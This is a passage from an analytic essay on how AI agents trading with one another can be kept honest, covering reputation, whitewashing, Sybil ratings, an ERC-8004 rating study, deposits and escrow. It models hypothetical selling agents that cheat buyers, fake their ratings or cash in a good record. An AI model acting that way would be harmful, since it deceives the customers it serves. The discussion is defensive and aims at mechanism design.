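Suppose the operator of the shipping agent plans to quit after one more sale. Cheating on that sale would save it the 25 cents that the table costs to compile. A successor with δ = 0.8 expects five sales, each with a profit of 25 cents. If a seller without a clean name would get no customers, the successor would pay up to $1.25 for the operator's clean name. Cheating would then cost the operator up to $1.25 to save 25 cents.

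*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) showed that names can keep their value even if everyone knows when the whole market will end. The model assumes that customers can't tell which sellers are good and don't see when a name is sold. Unfortunately, it has no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. In an extension of the model, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, as Kreps's solution requires.

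Customers often notice a change, for instance when an operator announces a new model. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) studied a market in which owners have to retire and customers notice the new owner. They found an equilibrium in which customers expect the new owner to be good too, so the name can still be sold at a premium. The same could hold for an operator that openly replaces its model, as long as customers expect it to choose the replacement carefully.

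But a valuable name does not always improve conduct. Filipovich (2000) found that, in several model economies with a finite number of generations, trade in names did not make sellers behave better near the end and could make outcomes worse. A name is most useful as a safeguard when the business has no foreseeable end, which is also when ordinary repeat dealing works best.

### When partners keep changing

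Many agents will rarely meet the same partner twice, but they may still behave honestly if cheating one partner leads others to punish them. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended the folk theorem to communities in which partners change. He also gave an example in which cooperation lasts even though each agent knows only its own experience.

The prospect of future dealings can keep agents honest even when their partners change, because cheating can spread. Suppose each agent keeps its deals until someone cheats it, then cheats everyone from then on. Four agents pair off at random each round, and one of them cheats. In the next round, the cheater has a one in three chance of meeting its victim again. Otherwise it earns 3 by cheating a new partner while its victim cheats the fourth agent, and after that all four cheat. Because retaliation arrives later than it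 would from a fixed partner, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.69 to deter cheating, compared to 0.5 in a fixed pair. At δ = 0.8, an agent that cheats can expect a total discounted payoff of 8.45, compared to 7 if it cheats in a fixed pair and 10 if it stays honest.

Large communities need a much higher δ. The number of agents that have turned to cheating can at most double each round, so cheating takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone in a community of 1,000. At δ = 0.8, most cheats would have stopped trading by then. However, Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) showed that contagion does not require excessive patience and can survive a small amount of noise. An open network of AI agents will almost certainly contain a few that cheat whatever happens, and these are a more serious problem than noise because they keep setting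 off new rounds of punishment.

Targeted punishment avoids this damage. If every agent can see who cheated, the next partner can retaliate at once, and the threshold falls back to 1/2. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky associate exclusion and punishment with small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, and contagion with large groups that have less information. AI agents might be able to use targeted punishment even in large groups, because a program can search a shared log of a million sellers about as easily as a log of ten.

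An agent that punishes a cheat must not be mistaken for one. Tewolde and colleagues' proof for changing partners uses a rule under which an agent loses its good standing only by cheating a partner in good standing. To apply the rule, an agent has to know its partner's past partners, and their partners in turn. The language models in the study cooperated much less with changing partners than with a fixed one, so a rule that works in theory may be hard for real agents to follow.

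### Leaving before the punishment

If agents are anonymous and can leave at will, a cheat can take 3 from one partner, move to the next and take 3 again. Fleischmann and colleagues mention Gnutella, a file-sharing network that declined as more and more anonymous users took files without offering any. An AI agent may need only a fraction of a second to find a new partner.

One solution is to make each new relationship less rewarding at first. In Fleischmann and colleagues' model, partners go through a few poor rounds before they cooperate fully, and a cheat must repeat those rounds with each new partner. With the payoffs used here, one opening round of mutual cheating is not enough. A cheat would get 1 and then 3 from each partner, which averages 2, the same as cooperating, and it would collect the extra point early. With two such rounds, its average falls to (1 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.67.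 A formula in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) also gives two rounds when δ is close to 1. Two rounds remain enough for lower values of δ down to 0.62.

Honest agents also have to go through these poor opening rounds. At δ = 0.8, two of them reduce the value of a new relationship from 10 to 8.2. Russell and colleagues also found that populations in which successful strategies spread tend to settle on longer opening periods than they need, so the loss could be greater in practice. Agents can reduce it by starting with small trades rather than none. The seller of shipping prices could start with tables for a single route, and the buyer could order larger ones as the relationship continues.

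Being able to leave also has benefits. As *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, people often punish a cheat by ending the relationship, and an agent stuck with an unforgiving partner can return to cooperation by finding a new one. Easy exit therefore does harm mainly when a cheat's new partners can't find out about its past.

### Future profit as a bond

A buyer can also influence how much a seller has to lose, because the price determines the profit on future sales. In Klein and Leffler's model, no court enforces contracts, sellers care only about money, and customers immediately tell one another about any cheating. Even then, sellers cheat if competition pushes the price down to cost, because the future sales they lose would have earned them no profit. To get good quality, customers have to pay more than the product costs to make.

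For the shipping table, the necessary price is easy to work out. Suppose the buyer pays first, so that only the seller can cheat. At a price of *p* cents, the seller saves 25 cents by sending nothing and loses a profit of *p* − 25 on each later sale. It stays honest if

25 ≤ (*p* − 25) × δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 25/δ. When δ is 0.99, a price of 25.25 cents is enough. The price rises to 31.25 cents when δ is 0.8 and to 50 cents when δ is 0.5. If δ is below 0.25, it exceeds the dollar that the table is worth to the buyer, so no acceptable price keeps the seller honest.

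A buying agent can therefore bargain the price too low. If it talks the seller down to 26 cents, it can rely on the seller only if δ is at least 0.96. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money", which customers pay so that the seller has something to lose. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, adds that the premium also repays sellers for what they invested in building a reputation.

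Rivals can't win customers by undercutting the premium, because customers who understand the seller's incentives will not trust a lower price. According to Klein and Leffler, firms compete instead by spending on things that are worthless without customers, such as advertising or an expensive sign. A firm that cheats and loses its customers also loses that investment, so the spending works like a deposit. Equipment can serve the same purpose if the firm owns it and can't easily resell it, but not if the firm rents it by the month. An AI agent that runs a rented model on rented servers has very little such investment to lose. Its customers would have to rely more on the premium or ask for an actual deposit.

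The account assumes that customers can identify each seller and that a cheat can't start again under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. The prospect of future business also gives no protection in a single deal so large that cheating pays more than all the later business put together.

### What speed and copying change

Frequent trade makes future business a stronger deterrent. Suppose a relationship has a 10% chance of ending each month. With one deal a month, δ is 0.9 and the seller needs a price of 27.8 cents to stay honest. With one deal a day, δ is about 0.9965 and the necessary price falls to 25.1 cents. Agents that trade every few seconds would need almost no premium.

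This benefit depends on how fast the buyer notices cheating. If the buyer takes a month to discover that the prices in the tables are made up, a seller with daily sales can cheat 30 times before it loses the customer. The premium is then about the same as with monthly deals. Frequent deals help most with goods that a program can check on arrival, and least with work such as forecasts, whose quality becomes clear only later.

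Copying can make it harder to keep a seller honest, because the seller can cheat more buyers before word spreads. Klein and Leffler's result requires that a cheating firm can't expand its sales too much before customers find out. With an interest rate of 5%, the increase has to stay below 20 times its normal output, which they considered a mild condition because a factory's costs rise steeply as it expands. But an agent that sends out empty files has almost no costs, and its operator can run as many copies as there are buyers. At δ = 0.8, a seller that can take payment from twice its usual number of customers before they find out needs a price of 41.7 cents to stay honest. If it can reach four times as many, it needs $1.25, which is more than the table is worth, and at five times no price is high enough. Buyers can protect themselves by warning one another quickly, or by refusing to pay in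 advance when a seller's orders suddenly jump.

Copies can also help buyers, because all copies of a buying agent can share one memory. If ten copies each buy a table every round and all stop after one is cheated, a seller that cheats one copy saves 25 cents but loses ten customers. The threshold for δ then drops from 1/2 to 1/11. But a seller that foresees the boycott will cheat all ten in the same round, which brings the threshold back to 1/2. The copies can prevent this by staggering their purchases, so that the first one cheated can warn the rest before they pay.

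## How far can a track record be trusted?

When buyers share their experiences, a new buyer can learn something about a seller before paying. How much the new buyer learns depends on what a dishonest seller would have done in the same deals.

### What a buyer can learn from clean deals

Suppose four out of five new sellers of shipping tables always deliver, and the rest have a 10% chance of cheating in each sale. A buyer that knows only this has a 20% chance of meeting a cheat. After the seller has made ten clean sales, the chance that it is a cheat falls to 8%, because a cheat gets through ten sales without cheating only 35% of the time. After 50 clean sales, the chance is about 0.1%.

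This calculation treats cheating as a habit. A seller that plans ahead may instead deliver for as long as a clean record is worth more to it than one theft. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied such players in games with a known last round, where the threat of lost business should fail to deter cheating even in the first round. They found that a small doubt about the players' motives was enough to make a reputation worth building in these games.

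Their reasoning also applies to the shipping table. Suppose a seller will make exactly ten sales to ten different buyers, and each buyer pays first and can see how the earlier sales went. One seller in a hundred always delivers, and the other 99 care only about money. A buyer gains 50 cents if the table arrives and loses 50 cents if it doesn't, so it pays when delivery is at least 50% likely. Only an honest seller delivers in the tenth sale, so the buyer must be at least 50% sure the seller is honest. In the ninth, 25% is enough, because a selfish seller that wants a tenth customer will sometimes deliver too. The requirement halves with each additional sale remaining, and it is below 1% when seven are left, counting the current one.

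Selfish sellers therefore always deliver the first three tables. From the fourth sale they cheat at random, more often as the end approaches, and in the tenth they always cheat. With 1,000 sales instead of ten, the first 993 would be safe. But buyers would learn nothing about the seller's motives from those 993 sales, because every seller would deliver. The chance that this one is honest by nature would still be 1%.

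A reputation can be worth building at a loss. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that a firm with several potential competitors may gain by fighting the early ones, even if each fight loses money on its own, because the later ones then stay away. An agent might likewise give away its first tables, or spend more pursuing a cheat than the cheat took.

In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine found a limit on how long a patient player needs to win over a series of one-time partners. Each time a seller delivers when buyers thought delivery was less than 50% likely, the chance that it is the honest kind at least doubles. If that chance starts at 1%, it passes 50% after six such deliveries. Buyers that refuse to pay see no deliveries, so the seller may have to give those six tables away, at a cost of $1.50.

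### Why reputations wear out

These results assume that buyers can tell cheating from a technical fault, but often they can't. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when monitoring is imperfect in this way, no player can permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest if everyone knew its motives.

Suppose honest sellers fail to deliver in 5% of sales because of technical faults, and a selfish seller also steals often enough to fail in 10%. If buyers start out 99% sure that the selfish seller is honest, they will still be 98% sure after one failure, so each theft does little damage to its reputation. But after roughly 220 sales, a buyer who could see the whole record would typically put the chance that the seller is honest at 50% or less.

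The theorem is about the very long run, and a reputation can do a lot of good before it fades. It also doesn't apply to a seller whose future profits already make honesty worthwhile. For other sellers, it is a reason to check how often deliveries fail, even when each failure has a plausible excuse.

### Three thousand clean deals

Buyers seldom know what share of sellers are honest, but they can still work out which cheating rates would make a clean record implausible. If a seller cheats with probability *p* in each deal, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean deals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean deals, a buyer can therefore be 95% confident that the cheating rate is below about 0.1%. A seller with a higher rate would have produced such a run less than one time in 20. At 0.1%, a buyer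 would lose an average of 0.05 cents on each 50-cent table.

A deal counts as clean if nobody noticed any cheating. If buyers notice only one made-up table in ten, 3,000 deals without a complaint put the cheating rate below 1%, rather than below 0.1% as they would if buyers noticed every one.

The bound also applies only to further deals of the same kind. Suppose a seller plans to deliver every 50-cent table, then take the payment for its first $10,000 order and deliver nothing. After 3,000 small deals, its record is as clean as an honest seller's, and it has made $750. If one new seller in a hundred has this plan, so does at least one in a hundred of those with 3,000 clean deals. A buyer about to pay $10,000 in advance should expect to lose $100 on average, ten times the expected loss at a cheating rate of 0.1%. More small deals don't help, because both kinds of seller behave identically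 in them.

Changing the model also shortens an agent's record. If the operator switched models after 2,900 deals, only the 100 clean deals since then involve the agent the buyer would now face, and the bound rises to 3%. The older deals are still evidence about the operator. Attestation could show buyers which version handled each deal.

Many copies of one agent can build up a record quickly, but their deals are less independent than those of different sellers. If a certain wording in an order leads one copy to send made-up prices, the other copies will probably do the same. Buyers would have no warning of this from three thousand clean deals if none of the orders used that wording.

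### New names and fake customers

A bad record deters a seller only if the seller can't shed it by whitewashing. Whitewashing also hurts honest beginners, because buyers can't tell them from cheats returning under new names. Every newcomer therefore has to go through something like the poor opening rounds described earlier. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that this loss is largely unavoidable as long as new names are free.

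In the shipping table, cheating one buyer saves the seller 25 cents, so a new name must cost more than 25 cents in fees or lost sales to deter cheating. An honest newcomer bears the same cost and earns it back within two sales. But an automated seller that cheats 1,000 buyers before a warning spreads saves $250. If a new name had to cost more than that, an honest newcomer would need over 1,000 sales to break even, and one that expected only five sales would stay out of the market.

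A cheat can also use many accounts at once that look independent, called Sybil identities. The computer scientist John Douceur, who introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can't keep such accounts out under realistic conditions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of an agent that registers many identities, which then vouch for one another and build up clean histories. A buyer sees what looks like a popular seller, and a real customer's warning gets lost among the praise.

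### Cashing in a reputation

A seller with genuine ratings may also decide to exploit them by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this decision for an agent that can cheat and then start again under a new name.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's reputation. *F* is its average score, and *M*, its maturity, measures how much evidence supports that score, with recent deals counting for more. These numbers determine *v*, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, *v* = √(*FM*), so the agent gets no business if either its average score or its maturity is zero.

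In each period, the agent either works honestly or cheats. Honest work earns a fee *f* per unit of volume, and the agent can spend some of it on better quality, which raises *F*. A cheating agent takes a share θ of the volume, pays a fixed cost to return under a new name and starts again near the bottom. The agent discounts later income by a factor β, which works like δ in the earlier examples. It cheats if the theft plus the value of starting again is worth more than carrying on.

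A better reputation increases both sides of this comparison, because customers entrust more to the agent today and the agent can expect more fees in future. If reputations change very slowly, the future fees are worth about *fv*/(1 − β) and theft brings in θ*v*. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with reputation if θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β), and shrinks if it is smaller.

The paper's main numerical example sets θ at 0.7, *f* at 0.06 and the cost of returning at 0.05. At β = 0.9, an agent with a volume of 0.3 should stay honest, because honesty is worth 0.18 to it and cheating about 0.165. At a volume of 0.9, honesty is worth 0.54 and cheating 0.585, so the more reputable agent cheats. Cheating becomes the better choice above a volume of about 0.45. If β is 0.95, future fees count for twice as much and the agent stays honest at every volume.

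In this model, as in Klein and Leffler's, the prospect of losing future profit discourages a seller from cheating, but here the gain from cheating grows along with that profit. A customer can limit that gain by keeping its orders small, even when the seller's ratings are excellent. The values in the example are illustrative, and the model leaves out fake ratings, which would make a reputation easier to rebuild.

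Gatta and colleagues also considered a deposit that grows with the agent's volume. In the example with β = 0.9, suppose the agent must deposit 10% of its volume and could have earned 3% a period on that money elsewhere. At a volume of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.495 and honesty 0.513. The agent now stays honest at every volume up to the maximum of 1.

Deposits also have drawbacks for honest agents. The agent gives up the return on the locked money, and Gatta and colleagues found that a larger deposit doesn't increase the effort honest agents put into quality and may reduce it. If the locked money could have earned more than 1 − β per period, a larger deposit can also make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, though under their assumptions never by enough to make an honest agent cheat. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, which the next section works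 out for the shipping table.

Deterrence also depends on what happens to the record after a theft. In their computations, cheating was generally profitable at fewer levels of reputation if a cheat had to start again from nothing than if it could continue under its old name with a damaged score. A rating system therefore deters cheating less if one theft barely changes a long-run average.

### ERC-8004, a rating system open to anyone

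*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a blockchain standard with three public registries, in which names and ratings cost almost nothing. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores client feedback, and the Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. The standard largely leaves it to others to turn the feedback into a reliable score.

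An early version of the standard on Ethereum's website warned that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents. In that version, clients could rate a seller only with the seller's authorisation. The contracts that went live in January 2026 let anyone rate an agent except its owner or an authorised operator, but an owner can get round this by opening another wallet.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* is a field study of every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to May 13, 2026. By then, the Identity Registry listed more than 170,000 agents. The study found the following on each chain:

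| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of faking a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
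| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, more than half have no link to a description. Even the small shares with a declared service may overstate the number of working agents, since anyone can declare a service that doesn't run. Registrations have still kept growing. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

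Faking a reputation is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and most agents have few ratings. On each chain, a single perfect rating lifts the median agent above 90 out of 100, so the cost in the table is the transaction fee for one rating. At the price on Base, 3,000 perfect ratings would cost about $8. The contract also accepts almost any number as a rating. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

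The numbers don't all measure the same thing. Some reviewers rate agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while hundreds of records on Base give an agent's revenue in dollars. Among agents rated on two chains, scores on one chain did not correlate significantly with scores on the other.

There is also little evidence that reviewers had dealt with the agents they rated. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain had no payment proof or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 payments use.

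The study flagged reviewers as Sybils if their wallets first received money from the same source. This test could wrongly flag unrelated customers of one exchange, and it can miss a careful operator who funds each wallet from a different place. But the behaviour of the largest groups is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then became inactive.

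Among agents that also had other ratings, removing flagged feedback lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so not all of it was praise. On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents that offered a service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. The agents that a buyer was most likely to consider therefore had the least reliable ratings.

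The Validation Registry could have provided a check on all this, but it had no confirmed deployment on the main networks during the study. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also left it out for lack of entries. Buyers with a lot at stake therefore had to rely on client ratings, which the standard recommends for small purchases.

The amounts at risk were small too. On Base, agents whose payments the study could trace had received a median of 70 cents, though this was still 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The study did not examine whether manipulated ratings led anyone to lose money. Its results are strong evidence against relying on free ratings from anonymous reviewers, but they don't apply to a record of real purchases by known customers.

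### What better records cost

The registry could easily define a standard scale and replace the average with the median, so that no single rating could move a score very far. But a median fails once more than half the ratings are fake, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base more than 90% of ratings were flagged.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that each rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. The registry would have to check that the payment happened, because on Base the study flagged 92.6% of feedback with a claimed payment proof, the same share as for feedback without evidence. Even a real payment proves little if the seller is paying itself, because it loses only the fee.

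*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by starting from the sellers that a buyer has already paid. Suppose a buyer has spent $4 with a weather service. Another customer has spent $8 with the same service and $8 with a mapping service that the buyer doesn't know. In one version of the method, the other customer adds $4 to the mapping service's score, the most that the buyer's own spending supports. To fake such a customer, the mapping service would have to spend money at the weather service and would not get it back. Its score can't exceed what it spends this way, however many identities it creates.

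Ramji and colleagues tested their ratings on x402 payments from March to August 2026. With the best version, an attacker had to spend $8,259 to reach the top of the list for all 813 buyers in the test, a fifth of what those buyers had spent. Under the usual method of recommending what similar customers bought, $358 was enough. The two methods predicted which new seller a buyer would pay next about equally well, each ranking the right one first for about 23% of buyers. Protection was weaker for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612. An attacker could reach the top of its list for $291, so stealing more than that would still be profitable.

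This method needs no new fees or identity checks, but it doesn't work for newcomers. A new buyer has no trusted sellers to start from, and a new seller has no score until it attracts a customer who shares a supplier with the buyer. Payments also don't show whether customers were satisfied. The proof that attackers can't get a score for free assumes that no honest customer has ever paid them. A seller that takes money and sends nothing breaks this assumption, since its victims' payments count in its favour. Giving more weight to customers who come back on later days would help, and it slightly improved the predictions in the test.

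AgentValve limits how much buyers can lose to new sellers. A new seller pays a nonrefundable entry fee, and one of several trusted accounts then extends it trust worth the same amount. A buyer can pay the seller only through a chain of trust that covers the whole payment. If the buyer is satisfied, its trust in the seller grows by the amount it paid. If not, the trust that supported the payment is permanently lost. A seller that pays a $10 fee and cheats straight away can therefore take no more than $10, which leaves it no profit. Creating more identities doesn't help, because each one needs its own fee or the trust of an honest buyer.

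These rules also limit a thief who patiently builds a good record, because they tie the size of an order to the size of the record. A seller of 50-cent tables would need almost 20,000 satisfactory purchases before buyers could send it $10,000 on trust. It could still take the money then, so the rules make the theft slower and more expensive to prepare but don't prevent it. Honest newcomers pay the fee too, and everyone has to rely on the trusted accounts at the start. Approving a typical payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, or 8% to 42% of the price of a table. The median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues' data is one cent, so approving it would cost more than the purchase.

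Verifying the people and companies behind agents would tackle both whitewashing and Sybil identities. A registry could then count all reviewers with the same operator as one, and attach a cheating operator's record to its next agent. But every buyer and seller would depend on the organisation that checks the documents. Operators would also lose their anonymity, and some honest ones may be unable or unwilling to take part. Ramji and colleagues add that such credentials establish who is behind an agent, not the quality of its service. Paying an evaluator to check each delivery would show that quality, but they cite minimum fees of around $1, twice the price of a table.

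To keep some privacy, Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted body issue each person a single pseudonym for a given market, using cryptography to avoid learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Nobody could then start again with a clean name. An operator that wanted fake customers would have to borrow other people's pseudonyms, and the owners would probably charge much more than a quarter of a cent.

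## How large must a deposit be to deter cheating?

A seller with no track record, or one that plans to quit soon, can still reassure a buyer by putting up something it doesn't want to lose. Economists call this posting a hostage. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, recalls Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. If the prisoner confesses to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him, the kidnapper can rely on his silence and let him go.

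Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade between firms. A good hostage is valuable to the giver but not to the taker. In his example, a king who must hand over one of his two daughters sends the uglier one, because the captors are less likely to keep her. Money is a poor hostage because the taker wants it too. A smart contract can make up for this by holding the deposit, so neither side can take it except under the agreed rules.

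### The deterrence condition

Suppose a buyer pays $1,200 in advance for a market report. Proper research would cost the seller $1,000 and a made-up report would cost almost nothing, so the seller gains $1,000 by cheating. Call this gain *G*. Let *q* be the chance that the buyer detects the cheating, *D* the deposit that the seller then loses, and *V* the profit on future business that it loses as well. The seller keeps *G* even if the buyer finds out. Cheating therefore costs it *q*(*D* + *V*) on average, and honesty pays at least as well if

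*G* ≤ *q*(*D* + *V*).

The smallest deposit that deters cheating is *G*/*q* − *V*. Suppose the seller would gain $1,000 by cheating (*G*), the buyer has a 50% chance of noticing (*q*), and the seller expects a total profit of $400 from two more orders like this one (*V*). The deposit must then be at least $1,000/0.5 − $400 = $1,600. This is more than the gain from cheating because a seller who cheats has a 50% chance of going unnoticed and losing nothing.

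An honest seller gets the deposit back, but at 10% a year, locking up $1,600 for 30 days costs it about $13, out of a profit of $200. The cost rises steeply when cheating is hard to detect:

| Chance of detection | Smallest deposit | Cost of locking it up for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $600 | $5 |
| 50% | $1,600 | $13 |
| 25% | $3,600 | $30 |
| 10% | $9,600 | $79 |
| 1% | $99,600 | $819 |

Below a detection rate of about 4%, locking up the deposit costs the seller more than the $200 profit, so an honest seller would turn the order down. Better checks are often cheaper than a bigger deposit. Raising the detection rate from 10% to 50% saves the seller $66 on each order, so it could gain by paying up to that much for an independent check of its work.

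The seller of the shipping-price table gains only 25 cents by cheating. If it will never meet the buyer again, a deposit of 25 cents is enough to stop it from sending an empty file, which any buyer would notice. If buyers notice only one made-up table in ten, the deposit must be $2.50. A regular customer may not need to ask for a deposit. At δ = 0.8, the seller expects another dollar of profit from the relationship, and the prospect of losing it deters cheating as long as the buyer notices at least one time in four.

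Buyers rarely know how much future business a seller has to lose, and a seller that can return under a new name may lose very little. A cautious buyer would therefore treat *V* as zero, which raises the deposit for the market report from $1,600 to $2,000.

### Putting the payment at risk too

Escrow reduces the deposit a seller needs, because a seller who cheats can also lose the payment. In the ordinary version, the buyer pays an escrow agent, the seller delivers and shows proof, and the agent checks the delivery before releasing the money. If nothing arrives, the agent refunds the buyer. Most online marketplaces work this way, and Amazon charges sellers 6% to 25% of the price (Goharshady 2021, *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*).

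With a price *P* in escrow, the deterrence condition becomes *G* ≤ *q*(*P* + *D* + *V*), and the deposit for the market report falls from $1,600 to $400. For the shipping table, the 50 cents in escrow is twice what the seller saves by cheating, so the seller needs no deposit if the buyer notices cheating at least half the time. But the buyer has to notice before the escrow releases the payment. If the buyer takes two months to discover that a report was made up and the seller is paid after one, escrow adds no deterrence.

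Escrow also lets the buyer cheat by taking the goods and never confirming that they arrived, so that the money isn't released to the seller. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) reports that many buyers did this on OpenBazaar, an online marketplace whose early escrow contracts had no deadline. A deadline solves this only if the seller gets paid when the buyer stays silent, and then a buyer who received nothing has to complain before the deadline.

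The escrow agent may also be dishonest. On the illegal marketplace Silk Road, buyers sent their money to the mediator's account, and the mediator could have kept it. OpenBazaar required signatures from two of three parties (the buyer, the seller and a mediator they had both accepted) to release the money, so the mediator could not take it alone.

### Deposits from both sides

A buyer and a seller can do without a mediator if both put down deposits. The idea is old. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) mentions Julius Caesar's account of the Belgae, who exchanged hostages when they united against Rome.

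In *Safe Remote Purchases*, a teaching example for the smart-contract language Vyper, both the buyer and the seller put down deposits. For an item priced at 100, the seller locks up 200, which it can withdraw until a buyer comes forward. The buyer then also locks up 200, half as payment and half as a deposit, and the seller sends the item. When the buyer confirms that it has arrived, the contract returns 100 to the buyer and pays the seller 300, which covers the seller's deposit and the price.

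Both sides have a reason to complete the trade. Once the item arrives, the buyer gets 100 back by confirming and nothing by staying silent. The seller gets 300 if it delivers and the buyer confirms, but loses its deposit of 200 if it sends nothing and the buyer refuses to confirm.

But either side can use the locked money for extortion. Suppose the seller sends nothing and tells the buyer to confirm anyway. If the buyer believes the item will never come and cares only about money, it will confirm, because confirming gets 100 back and refusing gets nothing. The seller then makes a profit of 100 without delivering. A buyer that already has the item can likewise demand 150 in a separate payment before it will confirm. The seller then ends up with 150 of the 300, which is still better than nothing.

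The contract has no option to cancel, even if the item gets lost in the post and both sides agree about what happened. The buyer then has to confirm a delivery that never took place and trust the seller to send back 100.

Goharshady proved that no contract can fully solve this problem for physical goods if it involves only the buyer and the seller, both care only about money, and the blockchain can run any program. In the proof, the seller makes its threat believable by opening two other contracts, in which it will lose more than it could gain from the sale unless it insists that it delivered. The buyer can see these contracts and knows that the seller will carry out the threat. Secret votes don't help, because the seller wants the buyer to know how it voted.

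The proof fails if the buyer would rather lose its own deposit than confirm a delivery that never arrived. Goharshady calls this irrational, but a developer could build a buying agent with a fixed rule against confirming missing deliveries. A seller that could read the rule would have nothing to gain from extortion, so inspecting that one rule would make the deposits more effective. A buyer that makes many purchases could get much the same effect from a reputation for refusing to confirm missing deliveries.

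For digital goods, the contract can sometimes check the delivery. In Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's version, the seller publishes a fingerprint of the file along with its deposit. If the buyer complains, it submits the file it received. The contract compares that file's fingerprint with the published one, and the side that cheated loses its deposit. They showed that with deposits of any size above zero, honesty on both sides is the only stable outcome, as long as neither side will accept a loss just to hurt the other. A malicious seller could still send an unreadable file, in which case both sides lose their deposits and the buyer also loses its payment.

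The fingerprint shows that the buyer received the promised file, not that the prices in it are correct. A proof that the software works correctly is also limited. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) verified a double-deposit contract by computer, but assumed that both parties follow the procedure to the end.

### ERC-8183, an escrow standard for agents

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a standard escrow contract for work done by agents and is still a draft. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Ethereum's ERC-8183 Could Unlock Secure Payments for AI Agents*, it came from Virtuals Protocol, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, and the Ethereum Foundation's decentralised AI team.

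Each job has three roles. The client pays, the provider does the work, and the evaluator decides whether the work is good enough. The client names the evaluator and sets a deadline when it creates the job. A job then moves through these stages:

| Stage | Where the money is | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | The client funds the job or cancels it |
| Funded | In escrow | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
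| Submitted | In escrow | The evaluator approves or rejects the work |
| Completed | With the provider, minus any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected | Back with the client | Nothing |
| Expired | Back with the client | Nothing |

If the deadline passes while the money is in escrow, anyone can trigger a refund to the client. This protects a client whose provider disappears, but a provider that finishes the work on time can also go unpaid because the evaluator didn't respond. The client may act as its own evaluator, in which case it can read the work, reject it and take its money back.

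The basic version doesn't require a deposit from the provider, so a provider that cheats can lose only the payment and its future business. For the $1,200 market report, the evaluator would have to catch at least 62.5% of made-up reports to deter a provider with $400 of future profit at stake, and 83% to deter a newcomer with no future profit at stake. Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation or staking for high-value jobs, mainly because a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes. The standard provides no way to appeal an evaluator's decision.

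Developers can add a deposit through hooks, extra contracts that run before or after each stage. In the *ERC-8183* discussion on Ethereum Magicians, a forum for Ethereum developers, one participant proposed an extension called AgentBond. Providers would put down a bond before accepting a job, and clients would receive it if the provider failed. The participant estimated that a complete job would cost $10 to $30 in transaction fees on Ethereum's main network, but 1 to 5 cents on cheaper networks built on top of it. Even the lower fees would be 2% to 10% of the price of a 50-cent table.

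Users of the sample code published with the standard would also have to trust its administrator, as they would an ordinary escrow company. The administrator can replace the contract's program, or raise the fee to as much as 100% while a client's money is already in escrow.

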